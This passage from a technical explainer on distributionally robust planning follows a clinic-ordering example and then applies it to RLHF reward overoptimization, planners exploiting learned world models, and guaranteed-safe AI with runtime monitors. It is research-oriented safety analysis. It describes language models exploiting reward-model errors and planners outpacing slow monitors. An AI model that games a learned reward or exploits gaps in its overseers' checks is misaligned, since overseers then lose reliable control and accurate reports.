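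Dependence between days is a separate problem. Keehan and colleagues assume independent records and leave dependence as an open question. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* covers Markov chains, but its formula for them has no drift term. As a rough guide, if dependence raises the clinic's sampling error by 73%, the best window grows from 42 days to about 60, and the radius from 32 doses to about 46. A run of busy days can come from drift or dependence, and a short history may not show which.

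### Monitoring that triggers recalibration

The clinic can recalibrate when it finds evidence of a change, rather than on a schedule. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that repeating an ordinary test forever to look for that evidence will eventually produce a false alarm, even if nothing changes. With an independent test at the 5% level every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%.

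Several recent methods avoid this by betting. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, bets each day against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, wealth does not grow on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Suppose the clinic's demand limit should have a 5% miss rate, and the monitor bets that the rate has risen to 20%. Each miss multiplies its wealth by 4, and each day without a miss multiplies it by 0.84. Three misses in a row raise its wealth from 1 to 64 and trigger the alarm. If the miss rate really is 20%, the alarm takes about 21 days. If the rate has risen only to 10%, the monitor's wealth still tends to shrink, and it may never raise the alarm. A monitor that bets on exactly 10% would take about 145 days to raise it. Farran spreads the bets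 over many possible changes. This monitor detects shifts about as often as its strongest competitors but takes much longer when only part of the data drifts.

Some monitors compare each new record with everything seen so far, including records that arrived after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that these later records gradually make the new pattern look normal, which weakens the evidence of a change. Comparing with a fixed reference sample avoids this, but the monitor then has to allow for errors in that sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) allows for these errors with an exact formula for how the next record should rank if nothing has changed.

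It often makes sense for a planner to monitor costs and ignore harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this for predictive models by testing whether average performance has become much worse than under normal conditions. After an alarm, the clinic can shorten its window, increase the radius or ask someone to investigate. Until the alarm, the clinic still uses the old radius, so the certificate may be false for the whole 21 or 145 days.

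### Past data cannot certify tomorrow's drift

Suppose demand has been 50 doses every day in two worlds, and tomorrow it will be 50 in one and 100 in the other. The records are identical, so any given statistical method sets the same radius in both, but the second world needs a radius of at least 50 doses. The drift bound excludes the second world by assumption, and the assumption is still needed however many records there are.

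Data can still help estimate past drift. If demand rises by half a dose every day, the averages of two successive 42-day windows differ by 21 doses, with a standard error of about 4. Changes that go back and forth are much harder to measure when each period supplies only one record. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids estimating drift. It compares the last $r$ records with the last $2r$ and keeps doubling the window while the two agree. Its error is within a constant factor of the best window's error. However, the algorithm does not report the size of that error, so it provides a window but no radius. It also targets the distribution of the latest record, so applying the result to tomorrow still requires an assumption.

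Keehan and colleagues suggest using the cost of past decisions to tune the drift profile. This assumes the world will keep changing at the same pace as before. That is a weaker assumption than no change, but it fails in the same way when the pace changes. A drift bound can also come from outside the records, such as from the number of patients who could switch clinics in a day. The bound has to include any change the plan itself causes.

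Protecting against sudden jumps requires a separate increase in the radius. If the clinic wants protection against a jump of 10 doses tomorrow, it must allow for every past record being 10 doses further off. Because the weights add up to 1, the radius rises by the full 10, from 32 to 42, whatever the weights.

If nobody can justify a bound on the drift, the analyst can work backwards from the budget, as with a break-even radius. Suppose the clinic can spend 60 a day and its recent records match the outbreak distribution. An order of 88 stays within budget up to a radius of 19.5 doses, which corresponds to a drift of about 0.12 doses a day and a window of 110 days. Staff can then discuss whether typical demand could move by more than 12 doses in 100 days.

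## When the planner searches for errors the set does not cover

A planner that tries ten plans will rarely come across the one whose cost the model badly understates, but a planner that tries a million will probably find it and choose it.

If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the planner's search does no harm, because the certificate holds for every plan at once. This requires that the analyst fixed the set before the search, that the planner computes the worst case exactly, and that the plan does not change the distribution it will face. Certificates that rely on a weaker condition than the set containing the true distribution don't have this protection.

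### A separate bound for each plan

In the earlier KL example, with ten equally good plans and a separate 95% bound for each, the certificate held only about 60% of the time. With 100 such plans and independent errors, the lowest bound is too low 99.4% of the time. The table shows the margin, in standard errors, that the analyst must add to each estimate to bring that chance back to 5%.

| Plans searched | Lowest bound is false | Margin needed, normal errors | Margin needed, only the variance known |
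|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.6 | 14 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | almost always | 5.3 | 4,472 |

If the errors are normal, searching many more plans increases the required margin only slightly, because the margin grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. If the analyst knows only the variance and has to use Cantelli's inequality, the margin grows as the square root of the number of plans. The margin a search needs therefore depends mostly on the tails of the errors, which are the hardest part to estimate from data.

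Smith and Winkler described this as the optimizer's curse. The lowest of 100 unbiased cost estimates is on average 2.5 standard errors too low, so adding a margin of 1.6 standard errors still leaves the lowest bound about 0.9 standard errors below the true cost. If the plans share the same records and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the lowest of the 100 bounds is below the true cost about 19% of the time.

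A radius that supports only the certificate has the same weakness. It needs retuning when the costs or the available plans change, and also when someone installs a stronger planner.

Coverage usually requires a larger radius. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, offer a way to keep coverage without paying for protection in every direction. They start from one candidate plan $\bar x$ and use the set

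$$\{Q:\ \mathbb E_Q[h(\bar x,Z)]\le\alpha\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a 95% upper limit on the candidate's expected cost. The set contains the true distribution whenever that single limit holds, so the certificate is 95% reliable for whatever plan the planner finds. The robust value is at most $\alpha$, because the planner can always choose the candidate itself.

Suppose the clinic's candidate is an order of 70 and the analyst has 50 further days of records. The order costs between 0 and 120 a day, so Hoeffding's inequality adds 20.8 to its average cost. If that average equals the true cost of 31.5, the robust value is at most 52.3, compared with 59.7 for the Wasserstein ball from 50 days. The analyst has to choose the candidate without looking at these 50 days, or the optimizer's curse returns. The set is also poorly suited to use across different plans, since its worst case can be very high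 for plans unlike the candidate.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a Bayesian prior. If the prior is right, the shrunken estimate of the winning plan is right on average, and a 95% posterior bound holds with 95% probability, however many plans compete. This is because the posterior does not depend on which plan the planner picks. If the prior is wrong, the bound can fail far more often. For example, if an analyst believes that the true costs of the 100 plans vary as much as the sampling errors do, but the costs are in fact all equal, the winner's bound is false 63% of the time. RSVF and other Bayesian methods that protect only the chosen policy carry the same risk.

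### When the truth lies just outside a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein certificate degrades gradually if the radius is slightly too small. In the dual formula for the worst-case cost, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport. Any fixed $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound at every radius, so the best $\lambda$ for the chosen radius $\varepsilon$ also limits the cost further out:

$$\mathbb E_P[h(\hat x,Z)]\ \le\ \text{robust value}+\lambda\,\big(W(P,\hat P)-\varepsilon\big)\quad\text{if } W(P,\hat P)>\varepsilon.$$

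The extra cost is at most the multiplier times the shortfall in the radius.

At a radius of 6 doses, the clinic orders 60, with a robust value of 44 and a multiplier of 4. At a radius of 10, it orders 84, with a robust value of 49 and a multiplier of 1. If the true distribution lies 10 doses beyond each plan's radius, the first plan could cost up to 84 a day and the second at most 59. The first plan has the lower certificate, but its cost bound rises four times as fast beyond the radius. A report on a robust plan should state the multiplier next to the radius, since most solvers already calculate it.

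The multiplier helps only if it is modest. It can be as large as the steepest slope of the cost, and that slope can be very steep when a complicated policy turns a tiny change in its inputs into a different action with a very different cost. Minimizing the robust value alone does not discourage such plans, but robust satisficing does because it minimizes a related slope directly.

### An omitted disaster has no limit

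For KL balls, the same formula works as long as the true distribution has a finite divergence from the nominal one. If a disaster has positive probability under the true distribution but zero under the nominal one, the divergence is infinite and no multiplier applies.

Suppose the clinic's freezer fails on one day in 1,000 and ruins stock worth 10,000. A backup freezer costs 5 a day and saves 10 a day on average. There is a 61% chance that 500 days of records contain no failure. In that case, a KL planner does not buy the backup at any radius, because every distribution in its set gives a failure probability zero, so the backup only adds cost. If the stock were worth 10 million, the expected loss would rise from 10 to 10,000 a day, but neither the plan nor its robust value would change.

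The planner can reach this plan without bad luck, because a safeguard against an omitted danger adds cost and no benefit in its model. The better the planner is at cutting costs, the more of these safeguards it removes. A likelihood set avoids the problem here if it lists freezer failure as a possible outcome. With the rule-of-three radius for 500 days, the set allows failures on up to 0.6% of days, a worst-case average loss of 60 a day, so the planner buys the backup. No ambiguity set of any family protects against a danger missing from the list of possible outcomes.

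### Why a small chance of a miss can dominate

Guo's rough bound on the expected excess cost includes the term $\eta B$, where $\eta$ is the probability that the set misses the true distribution and $B$ is the largest excess cost any plan can have. This term looks pessimistic because most plans have an excess cost far below $B$ even when the set is wrong, but whether the planner chooses one of those plans depends on how it searches.

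Suppose a planner has a million plans to choose from, and the ambiguity set misses the true distribution on 5% of data sets. Whenever the set misses, one of the plans appears to have the lowest loss but would actually lose 1 million. A planner that tries ten plans at random finds this plan with probability 1 in 100,000, so its expected loss is 0.5. A planner that tries every plan picks this one whenever the set misses, so the worst case in the bound becomes the typical result of a miss, and the expected loss is 50,000, which is exactly $\eta B$.

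A 95% confidence level is therefore too low when a powerful planner could cause a very large loss. Bringing $\eta B$ down to 10 would require a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. According to the formulas, this would raise the clinic's Wasserstein radius for 500 records only from 6.1 to 11 doses. But nobody can be 99.999% sure of the assumptions behind the formulas. If there is a 1% chance that the records come from different conditions than the plan will face, the expected loss could still be 10,000, and calculating the radius at a higher confidence level would not reduce that risk.

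### Plans that change the distribution they face

The clinic's records describe demand under its old ordering habits. If patients hear that the clinic rarely runs out, more of them may come. Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in 2020 and measured its strength by how far the distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the decision.

Suppose the clinic ordered 60 doses while it collected its records, and each extra dose on the shelf raises demand by 0.3. Ordering 84 doses then moves the true distribution by another 7.2 doses. The outbreak distribution was 5.2 doses from the records, so the new one can be 12.4 away, outside a ball of radius 10. With a multiplier of 1, the true cost could exceed the robust value by up to 2.4.

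To restore coverage, the analyst can let the radius depend on the plan:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\varepsilon_0+\kappa\,|x-x_0|,$$

where $x_0$ is the old order and $\kappa$ is the assumed sensitivity, here 0.3. If demand has no ceiling, each dose of change then adds 1.2 to the robust value. Even under the outbreak distribution, moving from 60 to 70 saves only 0.25 per dose, so the planner would stay at 60. A plan-dependent radius thus favors familiar plans, and it has to, because the records contain little information about what would happen under others.

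The clinic could instead change its order, collect new records and plan again. If it starts from the outbreak distribution and sets each order at the 80th percentile of demand, the orders go from 60 to 70 to 73 and settle at about 74. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges when costs are suitably curved and sensitivity is low. The plan it converges to may not be the best one. If the sensitivity were above 1, each order would move demand by more than the last until the ceiling stopped it.

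In plans with many steps, a new policy can also reach states that the old one never visited. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines its ambiguity set by the average KL divergence between the learned model and an alternative over the logged states and actions. Because only the average is limited, at a radius of 0.01 nats a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the log could have a divergence of 10 nats, which is almost no constraint. A pair absent from the log has no constraint at all. If the planner finds the true worst case, the certificate stays valid, but the planner avoids unfamiliar states and the plan may be poor as a result.

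Their theorem on the quality of the plan includes a concentrability coefficient, $C$, which is large when a good policy visits states that are rare in the log and can be infinite when the log omits them. The shortfall in reward is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\varepsilon+\text{sampling error}}.$$

If the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $C=1$, the most favorable ordinary case, then guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 out of a possible 100 requires a radius below 0.00000025 nats. But the radius used for coverage is 0.31 nats for 1,000 state-action pairs with 100 records each and ten possible outcomes. At the radius that supports the certificate, the guarantee about quality therefore places no useful limit on the loss.

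### Recalibrating on the same data

An analyst who tests a plan, finds its certificate too low, adjusts the radius and tests the new plan on the same records is also searching. Suppose each test only reports pass or fail. After $k$ tests, the results could have led to any of $2^k$ final plans, and a bound for the final plan has to hold for all of them. With Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin is then proportional to

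$$\sqrt{k\log 2+\log 20}.$$

Ten rounds of testing multiply the margin by 1.8, and fifty rounds multiply it by 3.5. If each test returns an exact cost, the analyst's choices can depend on the data in many more ways, and counting those ways no longer bounds the resulting error.

### Robust training against a learned reward

Developers of language models meet the same problem at a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answers they prefer, then trains the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. The language model acts as the planner and can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In a 2023 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked both the learned proxy reward and the score from a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for people. As training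 went on, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimization will reach, not just accurate on existing comparisons. A test on ordinary answers measures errors only on the kind of answers produced at the start of training.

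How far training moves can be measured in nats, as the KL divergence of the trained model from the initial one. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a classical inequality to bound the average reward error after training by this drift and the errors before it. If the initial errors are normal with standard deviation $s$, the inequality implies that training can exploit an average overstatement of at most

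$$s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In one experiment, the best model had drifted by 32 nats, which allows an overstatement of up to eight standard deviations. Picking the best of $N$ answers gives a similar formula with $\log N$ in place of the drift, so 32 nats corresponds roughly to picking the best of 80 trillion answers. A radius based on typical errors before training is therefore much too small by the end of training.

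Wang and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around the learned rewards. For each prompt, the rewards of all possible answers may differ from the learned ones by at most $\delta$ in total. They compare the usual robust planner, which maximizes the lowest expected reward, with their own method, distributionally robust regret optimization, which minimizes the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the model's reward and that of the best policy under the same rewards.

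Suppose, for example, that three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta=2$. The usual method gives the top two answers equal probability, which guarantees a reward of 1.5. The regret method gives them 75% and 25%, which lowers the guaranteed reward to 1.25 but also lowers the worst-case regret from 1.5 to 0.75. The regret method makes more use of the ranking, which helps if the reward model orders answers correctly but gets the sizes of their rewards wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that under this condition the regret method's true reward is at least as high as the usual method's.

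The experiments used a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained with groups of 16 answers per prompt and five random seeds. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The fixed radius was 40 per group, or 2.5 per answer. In the best version of the regret method, the radius grew in proportion to the KL drift. The table shows each method at the point where its gold score was highest. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms with no protection against reward errors.

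| Method | Gold improvement | Proxy improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, radius grows with drift | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Five reward models, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Five reward models, averaged | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Usual robust method | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The usual robust method did worse than no robustness. Its radius probably explains part of this. It allows for an error of 2.5 per answer, which is about as large as the whole improvement in the proxy, so the method plans as if the entire gain could be false. In runs with a better reward model, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed similarly because there was little error to guard against.

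The result supports letting the radius grow as the planner moves away from its data, but it is weak evidence that anyone could choose the right growth rate in practice. Wang and colleagues tuned the rate with the gold model, and the selected value was the largest one they tried. The table also reports each method at the point where its gold-model score peaks, and a developer who has only the proxy would not know to stop there. The gold model is also a learned model and can share errors with the proxy.

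### What a KL ball around an ensemble leaves out

Another common defence trains several reward models and penalizes answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual versions are all forms of KL robustness. If $p$ is the distribution of an answer's reward across the ensemble, the pessimistic reward is

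$$-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

A small $\beta$ acts like a large radius. As $\beta$ shrinks, the formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the average score. For normally distributed rewards, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, and this variance term is the disagreement penalty developers already use.

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. The average is 0.6. The pessimistic reward is 0.18 with $\beta=1$ and −0.84 with $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the variance formula gives −2.6, which is lower than any model's score, so the formula is unreliable when the penalty is strong. It also depends on the variance, which small ensembles estimate badly, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

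If all ten models make the same mistake and score a bad answer at 1, the pessimistic reward is 1 for every $\beta$. A KL ball around the ensemble contains only scores that some member gave, just as a KL ball around records contains only recorded outcomes. Training pushes the language model toward these shared mistakes because they carry no penalty. Hahami and colleagues say that the method is only as informative as the reward distribution behind it. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) lists methods by other researchers that build the set with total variation and Wasserstein distances, for both the reward and the policy.

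### Robust planning with a learned world model

A learned world model predicts what each action will lead to, and a planner can exploit its errors in the same way. *World Models* (2026), a survey, considers this especially dangerous when the planner works from a fixed data set, because it cannot collect data to correct the errors. The simplest defence is to search close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) biases the search toward sequences that the collected data support, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

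Chen and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst model in their KL set. They tested it on twelve simulated robot tasks, with random noise equal to 5% of each change in state. Their method scored 77.7 on average, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The next best method scored 70.7, and RAMBO, an earlier method that also trains against an adversarial model, scored 55.8. On the nine tasks they also ran without noise, their method scored 92.8, slightly below the best non-robust method at 95.9. They report that the radius should match the size of the disturbance, but a developer may not know that size before deployment.

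RAMBO also limits its adversarial model to plausible dynamics, so the large difference between the two scores probably comes less from the radius than from how each method finds the worst case. RAMBO updates the policy and the model in turn, while the new method accounts for how the worst-case model will respond to a change in the policy. In a comparison on one task, most of the gain came from also accounting for how the limit on the set would bind. Both methods only approximate the worst case, and the approximation can be too mild. A policy trained against it can exploit whatever it misses, so neither score comes with a guarantee. Random noise is also an easier test than an error that training pushes the policy towards.

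In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025), raising the radius from zero to a tuned value consistently lowered the long-run cost across training sets. Some of the robust controllers matched one with full information. Performance still varied widely from test to test, so despite the better median, the robust controllers were riskier than the one with full information.

*Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) keeps a formal guarantee over long plans by learning a new Wasserstein set at intermediate points and planning onward from there. It succeeded on all five of its benchmarks. In the hardest one, a neural network describes the motion of a truck with a trailer, and an error can grow by a factor of 1.21 at each of about 90 steps. Without new sets, the bound on an initial error would grow by a factor of about 28 million. The guarantee assumes the network describes the true dynamics,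 so it covers uncertainty about where the truck will go but not errors in the network.

### What guaranteed-safe AI asks of the set

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes certificates of this kind for powerful AI systems. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include uncertainty that nobody can express as a single probability, which in practice means a set of models. This set serves as an ambiguity set. If it contains the true model, the proof holds for every action the system might find, so the approach appeals to people who worry about systems more capable than their overseers.

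The guarantee then depends on the size of the set. Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose judging each action by the most harmful hypothesis that is still plausible. The reasoning behind the clinic's betting monitor shows how large such a set has to be. The ratio of the average likelihood of all hypotheses to the likelihood of the true one behaves like the monitor's wealth, so it has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$. If it never does, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta\pi$, where $\pi$ is its prior probability.

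If the true hypothesis has prior $\pi$, keeping every hypothesis with a posterior of at least $\delta\pi$ gives coverage of at least $1-\delta$ at all times, even if the system's own actions determine which data it sees. With a prior of one in a million and $\delta=5\%$, the threshold is 1 in 20 million, so the set holds at most 20 million hypotheses. This rule requires choosing $\pi$ instead of a radius. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, $\pi$ is zero and no threshold can make the set include it.

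Critics doubt that anyone can justify such a set for the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that the best available models of something as complicated as human biology are rough approximations that hold for short periods. A strong planner would search for where these approximations fail. A set large enough to be safe could also rule out every useful action, just as a large enough radius makes the clinic ignore its records.

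Defenders reply that the model need not describe everything. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answered its critics in 2025. Much of the defence depends on limited uses, such as managing a power grid, where engineers already use safety margins to allow for imperfect models. A set that allows too much is acceptable there if some useful plan still passes. Writing the assumptions down also lets outsiders challenge them one at a time, which is harder when a developer reports only that a system passed its tests.

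The defence is convincing for systems with well-understood physics, a short list of actions and plenty of data. Even there, testing alone cannot support very strong claims, because showing that certificates fail less than once in a million uses would take about 3 million independent trials without a failure. For an AI system that can write software, persuade people or design organisms, no one has a complete list of outcomes, and a robust value gives no limit for the disasters missing from the list. For these uses, the size of the set is a judgment, and a proof that relies on it is no more certain than that judgment.

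The framework also includes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, safer controller when observations contradict the world model. This protects against errors that show up early and do limited damage. The clinic's monitor needed about 21 days to detect a fourfold rise in the miss rate, but a planner that has found an error in the model may need only one action to exploit it.
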